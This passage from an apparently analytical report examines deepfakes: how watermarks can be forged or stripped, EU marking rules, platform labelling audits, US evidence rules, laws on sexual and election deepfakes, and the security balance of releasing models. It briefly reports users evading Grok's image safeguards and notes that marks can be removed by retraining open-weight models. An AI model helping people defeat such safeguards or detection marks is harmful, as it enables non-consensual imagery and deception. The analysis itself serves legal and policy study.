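Attackers can also forge watermarks. Desyatirikov mentions "watermark stealing", in which an attacker works out enough of a hidden rule to exploit it. A cruder method, which needs no technical skill, is to run a genuine photograph through an AI editor, make a trivial change and publish the marked copy. The mark would be accurate, since AI did process the picture, but a guilty politician could point to it as proof that the whole scene was fake. This would be a stronger form of the liar's dividend than a bare denial. A content credential from the original camera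 would be a good defence, because investigators could compare the two versions.

### Why a missing mark proves little

Most watermarks come from software that runs alongside the model, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave that software out. Developers can instead train a mark into the model, but users can retrain the model, which may remove the mark.

A missing mark is stronger evidence that a clip is real when more forgers use tools that add marks. Suppose 1,000 clips seem to show politicians in scandals, and 100 of them are fake. If 90 of the fakes carried marks, only 10 of the remaining 910 clips would be fake, or about 1%. But forgers have good reason to choose tools that don't add marks. If only 10 of the fakes carried them, 90 of the remaining 990 clips would be fake, so the lack of a mark should lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a clip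 is fake only from 10% to about 9%.

Defenders of marking reply that most AI-generated media comes from people using a popular tool with its ordinary settings, not from determined forgers. These people include hurried students and people whose jokes are later reposted by strangers as news. Zhang and colleagues accept this despite their theorem. They think weak marks can make cheating and misinformation less convenient and help developers keep machine-made text out of training data. This seems right for most synthetic media, but weak marks offer little protection against a well-prepared fake released just before an election.

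Another response is to mark genuine recordings. If a broadcaster signs everything it publishes, an unsigned clip with its logo deserves suspicion. But it would be unfair to distrust everyone's unsigned media. C2PA itself says only "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, and it does not want unsigned media to be treated as second class. A bystander who films a beating on an old phone has no credential to offer, and Rini argued partly that recordings help people whose word others discount.

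### The European Union's rules

Marking has been a legal duty in the European Union since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. The European Commission's *Article 50* divides the duties between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic sound, images, video and text, and must make the output detectable, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Conventus Law warns that a company can also take on the duty by building a product around someone else's model.

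Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The EU's ban on nudification tools began on the same day (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Deployers must tell people when a deepfake is artificial. The law's definition of a deepfake includes places and events, so it could cover an invented battle that shows no identifiable person. For obvious satire or fiction, the notice must not spoil the work. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring a reviewer with real expertise and the power to reject the text, so a quick skim is not enough.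 Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, says deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden watermark because people have to be able to see the notice.

These duties have a large gap. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use. A private person who posts a deepfake of a neighbour therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it.

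The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to explain how companies can comply. The code generally requires two layers of marking for images, sound and video, in practice a signed record and a watermark (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Plain text needs only a watermark, and only above 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied to critics that nudging a model's word choices makes its writing worse only in very short texts (quoted in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 2026).

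About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ByteDance and the company behind Grok are not on the list, but Article 50 applies to systems on the European market whether or not their providers sign.

Signatories must also offer a detector and, by 2 February 2027, give the public a way to check a file without trying each company's detector. They were far from meeting these requirements in August 2026, when Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled five of them.

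### What platforms show, and how readers respond

A hidden mark helps ordinary viewers only if a platform turns it into a label. In March 2026, Indicator published an audit of five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. Its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and posted them.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
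| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Generators caused some of the labelling failures. Meta apparently did not attach content credentials to material from its own AI site, although it helps to run C2PA. Labelling could work well when the generator attached credentials. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the audit that came from OpenAI's models. The audit predates Article 50, which may have improved labelling since, but the article's marking duties apply to providers, not to platforms that only host a clip.

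There is less evidence about how labels affect readers. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something. The research mentioned earlier found that telling readers AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. Both findings could hold, because people may skip labelled material more often but be persuaded just as easily when they read it. A label could then reduce a propagandist's audience without protecting the people who remain in it. An honest charity would also lose readers if it labelled an accurate leaflet that it wrote with AI.

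The design of a label matters too. Freshfields reports that when the EU tested its new icons in several countries, users noticed and understood them much better with a word such as "modified" beside the symbol. According to PPC Land, Meta has warned that too many different labels could end up "overwhelming people". The concern is reasonable, even though Meta has an interest in lighter rules.

Incomplete labelling may also make unlabelled fakes more credible, because users may take the absence of a label as a sign of authenticity. Suppose half the images in a feed are AI-made and the platform never labels a genuine one by mistake. If it labels 67% of the AI images, about a quarter of the unlabelled images are still AI-made. At the labelling rate Indicator measured on Instagram, 46% of them would be.

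## Fabricated recordings in court

Jurors have more information for judging whether a recording is real than someone who sees it on social media. Before jurors in an American court see a recording, someone usually has to explain where it came from, and the other side can question that person under oath. Judges and scholars disagree about whether deepfakes require changes to these procedures.

### How a recording becomes evidence

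In federal courts, the party offering a recording has to authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the rules, describes this as a low standard. The judge only has to decide whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. A judge who thinks a recording is probably fake should still admit it if a reasonable jury could find otherwise.

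The usual way to authenticate a recording is to call a witness who knows what it shows. If nobody saw the event, the party offering the recording can show that the process or system that made it gives accurate results. For example, a shop manager who was at home during a robbery can explain how the security cameras work. The same provision covers simpler devices, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* mentions electric scales and blood pressure machines. Under Rule 902, some items, such as newspapers and certified computer records, need no witness to authenticate them.

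Once the judge admits a recording, the jurors decide how much weight to give it, and they may reject it altogether. The opposing party can cross-examine the witness, call an expert or offer evidence that contradicts the recording.

### Fakes in evidence, and genuine footage under attack

A party can mislead a court by presenting a fake recording as genuine or by claiming that a genuine one is fake. Lawyers call the second tactic the "deepfake defense", and it is the courtroom version of the liar's dividend. Stricter rules for admitting recordings help keep out fakes, but they also make it easier to exclude genuine recordings.

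*Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) cites a British custody hearing at which a mother used deepfake audio to make her former husband seem dangerous to their children. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. The record of the dismissed case contains no ruling on whether the material was authentic, and nobody has established that the informant used AI.

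Known cases are rare. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026 and received 931 replies. Only 15 judges said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those had seen this once. But the survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, which handle most family disputes. Brinsa notes that a Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

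Courts have published more rulings on the deepfake defense, and judges have mostly rejected it when the party raising it offered no support. In *People v. Smith* (2021), a Michigan appeals court upheld a decision to admit social media posts that the defendant said included deepfake photographs. In a 2024 New York case, *In re Gabriel H.*, one party argued that videos deserved little weight because they "could be" deepfakes. The court gave them great weight, citing clear evidence that they were reliable.

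Judges have also stopped lawyers from raising general doubts about digital evidence. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court agreed that jurors should not see a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after a lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

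These rulings suggest that courts can deal with unsupported accusations. They are less reassuring for an actual victim of a convincing fake whose only evidence is their own denial.

### Fakes that no test can catch

Diamantis and colleagues focus mainly on what they call "deepest fakes", which would cost nothing to make and which no examination of the content could distinguish from authentic media. They argue that evidence law should prepare for these fakes now, because a solution that works against perfect fakes will also work against imperfect ones.

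Experts could not, by definition, detect such a fake. Diamantis and colleagues think detection will eventually fail in practice too, because developers can use each new detector to train a better generator. For example, researchers once caught deepfakes by their unnatural blinking, but generators soon produced more natural blinking. The article's explanation relies on an older design in which one network makes fakes and another tries to spot them. Many current generators work differently, but a forger can still make 20 versions of a clip and submit one that a detector passes. Today's detectors catch many fakes, so courts have not yet reached the situation the article describes.

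Diamantis and colleagues also do not expect devices that certify their own recordings to solve the problem. In 2018 researchers showed that they could alter footage on police body cameras, and someone could still use a certifying device to film a fake playing on a screen.

Criminal penalties have a similar weakness, because prosecutors can punish a forger only if somebody can show the recording is fake. Witnesses still lie even though perjury has long been a crime. According to the article, bans are likely to help some victims but not to stop people from making fakes, and free-speech law limits how broad a ban can be.

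The article draws on the philosophy of scepticism to explain how people could still learn the truth. René Descartes imagined a demon that fed him illusions, and asked whether he could then know anything about the world. One modern reply is that people may trust their senses until they have a specific reason not to, and nobody has any evidence of a demon. Another is that a world run by a demon would be so different from ours that our ordinary beliefs could not easily have been false.

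Neither reply works well for deepfakes, because people really do make them. If perfect fakes were common, a juror who relied on footage alone could easily have been wrong even if the footage was real, like Henry, who sees a real barn in an area full of fake ones.

However, jurors rarely have to rely on footage alone, and Diamantis and colleagues base their solution on this. They find that early twentieth-century courts faced the same difficulty with spoken testimony, paintings and photographs, which were all easy to falsify. Courts guarded against this by letting each side test the other's evidence and having every item judged by its context. Diamantis and colleagues propose using the same process, perhaps with minor procedural changes, and expect jurors to become shrewder about recordings.

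Courts decided cases for centuries without any recordings, which is a good reason to think that trials would survive perfect fakes. But jurors would lose the independent check on witnesses that Rini values, so this history is weaker evidence that little would be lost.

Testing evidence in this way also requires a capable opponent at the right time. In the Texas case, the fabricated material led to an indictment by a grand jury, which normally hears only from prosecutors. Most American criminal cases end in plea bargains, so no trial jury weighs the evidence. Many people in family court have no lawyer.

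The article also dismisses rival proposals too quickly. It objects that they all assume there will be some way to tell fakes from genuine media. That objection is fair for proposals that depend on expert analysis. But another proposal would have lawyers find whoever made a video and would make courts wary of footage whose origin nobody can determine. This could work against a perfect fake, because it relies on the recording's history instead of its content. However, it might also deprive courts of genuine footage from anonymous bystanders.

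### The rules on the committee's table

The advisory committee has drafted Rule 901(c), which concentrates on a recording's history. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, or the jury will not see it.

The first step is meant to stop a bare accusation from forcing the other side into an expensive inquiry. The committee justifies the second step's higher standard by noting that anyone can now make a deepfake cheaply. At that stage, a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough, because the witness may sincerely mistake a fake for the real thing. This reasoning makes sense for someone who recognises a friend's voice on a clip sent by a stranger, but less so for the person who made the recording, who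 may be lying but is unlikely to be mistaken.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, has suggested a list of eight facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the item, and the proponent's known use of AI tools. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what people can see or hear in the recording. That makes the list useful against very good fakes, but much of the relevant information will be on the proponent's own phone or computer.

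The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it would not apply to cheap fakes, though they could mislead jurors just as badly. It might not even have covered the Texas material.

Proposed Rule 707 instead covers evidence that everyone knows came from AI. Suppose a police officer runs a facial-recognition program and tells the jury that it matched the defendant, but doesn't know how the program works. An expert who gave the same opinion would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. Rule 707 would apply those requirements to the program's output, and the latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system. A party would presumably also have to meet them before showing jurors a detector's printout with a 97% probability that a recording is fake.

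Neither rule is in force. In 2025 the committee decided to keep Rule 901(c) in reserve, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains. It published a draft of Rule 707 for comment that August and received mixed responses. The American Civil Liberties Union said the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. In a letter reproduced by U.S. Courts (2026), the Justice Department replied that judges had handled machine output well for years and that the rule would make trials more expensive.

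In May 2026 the committee postponed both drafts until it could consult technical experts. It did so in Boston on 15 October, where Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect science to provide a way to detect AI-generated images. Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

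Waiting is defensible because there are so few known cases. But the committee may be too hopeful in planning to act quickly if fakes become common, because a new federal rule normally has to go through public comment, the Supreme Court and Congress.

### A disputed threat under both rules

Suppose Maria sues Paul, her former business partner, and offers as evidence a 20-second audio clip in which a voice like his threatens to burn down her shop. She says she recorded it on a phone she has since lost, and that the only remaining copy is one she emailed herself. Nobody else was present. Paul swears he never said it and that she must have cloned his voice.

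Under the current rule, Maria testifies that she made the recording and that the voice is Paul's. A reasonable jury could believe her, so the judge will probably admit the clip even though she has an obvious interest in winning. Paul's lawyer can ask Maria about the lost phone and her motives, and the jury decides whom to believe.

Under draft Rule 901(c), Paul has to produce evidence of fabrication before the judge will look into it. It is unclear whether his sworn denial would be enough. If it were, almost anyone willing to deny a recording under oath could trigger the inquiry, but requiring more might leave an innocent person unable to challenge a perfect fake. Capra's list would help Paul because the original file is missing and the emailed copy may lack details of when and how it was made, though people with genuine recordings also lose their phones.

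If the judge decides that Paul has shown enough, Maria must prove that the clip is probably authentic, and her own word will not ordinarily suffice. If the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the clip is genuine, the jury could still hear it under the present rule, but the judge would exclude it under the draft.

Now suppose Maria also has a text message she sent her sister that evening describing the threat. If the judge thinks such a message is three times as likely to exist when the clip is genuine as when it is fake, the odds that the clip is genuine rise from 40:60 to 120:60. That is a probability of about 67%, so the judge admits the clip. Paul could still tell the jury that it is fake.

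Without the message, Maria could still testify about the threat, but she would lose her best evidence. The draft would protect Paul if she had cloned his voice, but it could also protect him if he really had threatened her when they were alone.

### Canada's approach

Canada has started with non-binding advice to judges. The Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines in October 2026 (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). They explain how to apply existing law to both dangers. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it just because the technology exists nor dismissing it automatically.

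The guidelines cite *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage. The American rulings are similar. Ontario may soon go further than the American federal courts, since its Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) that the committee expected to have the text in November.

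## Laws against harmful fakes, and free speech

Rules of evidence help a court decide whether a recording is fake, while other laws determine whether anyone must pay damages or go to prison for making or sharing it. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), Chesney and Citron found that no American law banned deepfakes as such. They argued against a general ban because it would apply to harmless editing and officials could use it to punish people who mocked them. Instead, they examined which harmful fakes existing laws already covered.

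### What older laws cover

Defamation law covers a fake that damages someone's reputation because people believe it. States may let a private person win by showing that the defendant was careless about the truth. A politician or celebrity must show that the defendant knew the material was fake or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is easier to prove against the person who made the fake than against someone who believed it and passed it on.

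A victim can also sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires "extreme and outrageous conduct". Chesney and Citron thought that creating and circulating a deepfake sex video would probably qualify. Such a suit is useful against labelled fakes because the victim doesn't have to show that anyone was fooled.

Privacy, publicity and copyright law give victims of deepfakes limited help. One privacy claim covers the publication of private facts, but a face in a public photograph isn't private. The right of publicity covers commercial use of a person's likeness, so it helps an actor who appears in an advertisement without permission, but rarely someone whose former partner makes a fake for revenge. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman may have a claim if the faker used her selfie, but not if he used a picture taken by a friend.

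Some fakes are also crimes. Someone who clones a daughter's voice to get money commits fraud, whatever software they use. Cyberstalking is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and several states punish harmful online impersonation. But Chesney and Citron noted that local police often lack the training to pursue online abuse, and expected police to act only in extreme cases.

All these laws are of little use if the victim cannot find the maker or the maker lives abroad. A lawsuit is also expensive and may draw more attention to the fake.

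Platforms are easier to find than the people who post fakes, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing platforms over what users post. Courts have applied this immunity even to sites that solicited illegal material. Chesney and Citron proposed that platforms should keep the immunity only if they took reasonable steps against illegal use. They also suggested capping damages and setting an expiry date for the change, to limit the risk that companies afraid of being sued would delete lawful speech.

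Some fakes, such as invented footage of a riot, harm no particular person who could sue. Prosecutors could charge the maker with incitement only if the footage was intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. The Federal Trade Commission mainly polices commerce, and the Federal Election Commission mainly polices campaign money, so neither has clear authority over such a video.

### New laws on sexual images

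Congress left Section 230 in place and passed a narrower law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult online without their consent, if doing so causes harm or the publisher intends it to. Agreeing to the making of a picture does not count as consent to its publication. The offence does not apply if the picture concerns a matter of public interest, or shows something the person voluntarily exposed in public. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish a sexual deepfake is also a crime.

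The Act leaves out some of what victims complain about. It punishes people for publishing a fake but not for making one, so the creator of Öhman's secret video would commit no offence. It covers only nudity and sexual conduct, which excludes many of the bikini pictures that Grok produced. It also defines a "digital forgery" as a picture that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. A defendant could argue that a picture with a large "AI" label doesn't meet this definition. The wording gives that argument some force, but a court ought to resist it because a label does little to reduce the humiliation.

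Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). It had already sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*). It then sent warnings to 12 nudification sites that gave victims no way to request removal (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). In September it was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline.

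Critics fear that people will use the removal rule to take down lawful pictures. A request must include a signature and a brief statement of the person's good-faith belief that the picture is non-consensual, but it does not have to include proof. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable, even if the picture turns out to be lawful.

Suppose keeping one picture online is worth $1 to a platform, and the FTC would impose the maximum penalty for one in every 1,000 valid requests the platform ignored. Ignoring a valid request would then cost about $53 on average. The platform would save money by removing any picture with more than about a 2% chance of being non-consensual, without paying anyone to investigate. An adult performer could have legal work removed this way if a hostile stranger posed as her and sent requests.

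President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. It would not help him much against ordinary satire, since the duty to remove content covers only intimate images. The Act doesn't require platforms to offer a quick appeal to whoever posted a picture. Such an appeal would reduce the risk of lawful pictures being removed, and the platform could keep the picture offline until it had decided the appeal.

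England and Wales also punish people who make these images. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share an intimate deepfake without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to create one, and the government brought these offences into force in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode. Making the secret video in Öhman's example could therefore be a crime there, though the police would seldom learn of it.

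The European Union has concentrated on the software. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for amendments that include a ban applying from 2 December 2026, according to its *AI Act* press release. The law firm Cooley explains that a company may not supply an AI system in the EU if the system's purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of how it works. A business that uses an AI system but does not supply it breaks the rule only if it uses the system to make such images.

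Like the labelling duties, the ban does not cover purely personal use, so punishing private individuals is left to national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

### What the First Amendment allows

American legislators have less freedom to write such laws, because the First Amendment protects many false statements. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court reasoned that people who feared punishment for honest mistakes would also avoid saying true things. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it ruled for a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Six of the nine justices agreed that a statement does not lose its protection just because it is false.

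The government can still punish lies that cause recognised kinds of harm, such as fraud and perjury. A law that restricts other speech because of its content usually has to pass "strict scrutiny", which means the government must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve its aim.

In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, which shows how such a law can survive a free-speech challenge. Masnick (2026) sets out the court's reasons in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*. The law defined the forbidden images precisely, covered only private material, and applied only to people who shared it intentionally and without consent. It also had seven exemptions for purposes such as medicine, journalism and science.

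Minnesota's newer law on nudification is much broader. It prohibits companies from letting users create a realistic picture of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original photo, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That seems to include an adult who alters a photo of themselves, or an artist working with a willing model. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. If a court counted each picture as a separate violation, 1,000 pictures could cost a company $500 million, so a cautious developer might block lawful nudes as well.

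Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1. xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. In September a federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge also observed that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

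On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while it considers xAI's appeal. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Neither court has decided whether the law is constitutional.

Masnick thinks it clearly isn't. Minnesota replies that because xAI is challenging the whole law, it has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. That test is hard to meet, since most people who digitally undress a stranger in a photograph surely do so without consent. Still, leaving out consent is a serious weakness in a law meant to protect people from images they did not agree to, and legislators could fix it by adding lack of consent as a condition.

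### Election laws

More than half of US states regulate deepfakes in elections, usually by requiring a label or banning deceptive deepfakes shortly before a vote. In 2019, Chesney and Citron doubted that bans on election lies would survive in court, because judges especially distrust governments that police political speech. They thought labelling rules and bans on impersonating candidates had a better chance.

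In 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement that made her seem to call herself a "diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was parody. California then passed one law against distributing materially deceptive election content and another that required large platforms to remove or label it. The first law allowed satire only with a prominent notice, which Kohls said would fill his whole screen.

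In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of California's distribution law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230, and then the distribution law because it violated the First Amendment. California had good reason to worry about deceptive videos, but making comedians cover their jokes with a notice was a poor way to deal with satire, because it restricts people who are not trying to deceive anyone.

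Kohls did worse against Minnesota's election law, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to block in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The judge found that Kohls had no standing to challenge the law because his labelled parodies fell outside it. The judge also found that his fellow plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had waited too long. X has also sued over the law, so the law's constitutionality remains in dispute.

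Fakes about the voting process are easier to regulate. In 2018 the Supreme Court indicated that states may ban messages meant to mislead voters about how to vote. A conviction is still not certain. The consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire received a $6 million federal fine, but in 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

### Rights over a face and voice

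Some proposals would give people control over any realistic copy of themselves, whether or not it is sexual or deceptive. These proposals are close to Kirkpatrick's view that people have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice. In 2025 Denmark's government proposed adding such a right to copyright law. The right would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations, with exceptions for parody and satire, and would last for 50 years after death.

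The NO FAKES bill, which American senators reintroduced the same year, would create a similar federal right. People could sue those who made or shared unauthorised replicas, and companies whose products were designed mainly to make them. Platforms would have to remove replicas once notified. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill to create a removal procedure for deepfakes. A few senators raised First Amendment concerns but expected to resolve them before a full vote.

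Removal duties pose a greater risk to free speech when they cover political fakes than when they cover sexual images. A moderator can usually tell at a glance whether a picture is intimate, but deciding whether a clip is satire requires judgement and some knowledge of politics. A platform facing a short deadline and a large potential fine will probably remove the clip.

### Whether deepfakes raise a new free-speech problem

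In *Freedom of expression meets deepfakes*, Barber (2023) argues that they don't, although he thinks deepfakes pose a serious new danger to democracy. He first rejects the idea that fakes deserve no protection because they are fake. That idea would let a government suppress satire, such as the work of Bruno Sartori, a Brazilian comedian who uses deepfakes to mock anti-democratic politicians.

A more promising policy protects "overt" deepfakes, which their makers expect viewers to recognise as artificial, and restricts "covert" ones. Barber considers an argument that covert fakes express nothing. Someone who secretly wets a pavement to make it look as if it has rained says nothing about the weather. Likewise, someone who plants a fake video fakes evidence rather than stating an opinion.

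But to enforce this policy, officials would have to tell covert fakes from genuine recordings. If software could not do this, they might judge a video of a politician taking a bribe by their existing opinion of the politician. A labelled fake can also become covert when someone shares it without the label, as Musk did with the Harris video. And a person who posts a clip with the comment "This may or may not be genuine, what do you think?" is expressing something, perhaps sincerely.

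Barber concludes that governments should treat deepfakes like other speech that is likely to do similar harm, regardless of how it was produced. A racist deepfake that is openly artificial is like a racist cartoon, and a country can apply the same rule to both, whatever that rule is. He uses John Stuart Mill's example of the claim that corn dealers starve the poor. Mill would protect this claim in a newspaper but not in a speech to an angry mob, where it is more likely to cause harm.

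The court cases mostly support Barber. The disputes in Minnesota and California concern consent, satire and how broadly a law applies, all issues that judges had considered long before deepfakes. He is less convincing when he suggests that treating deepfake pornography as harassment or defamation would "quickly and easily" justify suppressing it. A labelled sexual image may deceive nobody, and its maker may never contact the woman it shows, so it may not count as either. Legislators therefore needed a new offence, though the limits that keep it compatible with free speech are familiar.

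### Two test cases

Suppose a comedian posts a deepfake of a candidate for governor promising to tax rain, labelled "parody" throughout. Suppose also that a man posts an unlabelled AI-generated nude picture of his neighbour, a private person. The table shows how the main kinds of law would probably apply to each.

| Law | Labelled satire | Unlabelled sexual image |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | No, because viewers won't take it as fact | Yes, if it harms her reputation |
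| Emotional distress | No | Probably |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | Yes |
| EU ban on AI systems | No | Yes, if the system that made it lacked adequate safeguards |
| Proposed likeness rights | Exempt as satire | Probably |
| State election laws | Depends on the state's rules on labels | No |

The comedian's protection in the United States goes back to *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. The Supreme Court held that a public figure could not win damages for the distress a parody caused unless it contained a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. Falwell lost because nobody could reasonably have taken the advertisement as fact.

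If a rival's supporter removed the label from the satire and reposted the clip as a real speech, that person might be liable for deceiving voters, but it would be unfair to blame the comedian. Adding a label to the neighbour's picture would weaken her defamation claim, but most of her complaint would remain because she never agreed to the picture. A law on political fakes should therefore depend mainly on deception, and a law on sexual fakes mainly on consent. A statute that used one test for both would either restrict satire or permit sexual fakes that carry a label.

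### Who should be liable

The maker of a harmful fake usually deserves the most blame but is the hardest to catch. Suppose victims can identify one maker in 50 and win $10,000 from each. The average maker would then expect to pay $200, or less if some can't pay. Criminal penalties help with makers who have no money, but only if the police find them.

People who share fakes should be liable when they know what they are doing. Anyone who reposts a nude picture of a private person can see what it is and should ask whether that person agreed to it. But people may repost a fake political clip because they believe it is real, and punishing honest mistakes would also discourage people from sharing genuine recordings.

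A platform often cannot know that a picture is non-consensual until somebody complains, so a duty to respond to complaints is fairer than automatic liability for everything users post. However, this duty does not prevent harm in the hours before a complaint or remove copies from other sites.

Developers can prevent some fakes before anyone makes them. MPR News reports that xAI has begun suing users who allegedly evaded Grok's safeguards. Masnick (2026) points out in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* that a number of people are also suing xAI over sexual images that Grok produced. A user who works hard to defeat a safeguard bears most of the blame, but a company can also be at fault for making abuse easy if it lets anyone create a fake nude of a stranger with a one-sentence prompt. Section 230 may not protect such a company, because it covers material that someone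 else provided, and the chatbot produced the picture itself.

The threat of liability seems to influence developers. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the judge ruled on xAI's request in September. Users who post anonymously have much less reason to change their behaviour.

The EU's test is better than Minnesota's because it depends on whether the abuse was foreseeable and whether the safeguards were adequate. A company that had made a serious effort to prevent abuse would have a defence if a determined user got past its safeguards, while one with token filters would not. The test also excludes images that users can get only by making significant technical changes to the system. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has a good defence if someone had to retrain it extensively to make such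 images, but not if the downloaded version would produce them on request.

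## Who gains when a model is released

A developer can publish a new model's weights, let customers use the model on the developer's own computers, or give it only to selected organisations. The security case for each choice depends on the offence–defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

### Whether defenders can use the knowledge

The term "offense-defense balance" comes from international relations, where scholars have applied it to weapons such as the machine gun. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply it to published research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publication gives attackers and defenders the same knowledge, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask which side can do more with it.

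Attackers gain most from a published discovery if they are skilled enough to use it but not to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a trained model extends the range to people who could not afford to train one.

Defenders gain only if they can act on what they learn. When a researcher reports a software flaw, the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys and change the locks in every affected building. At the extreme, publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs but would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

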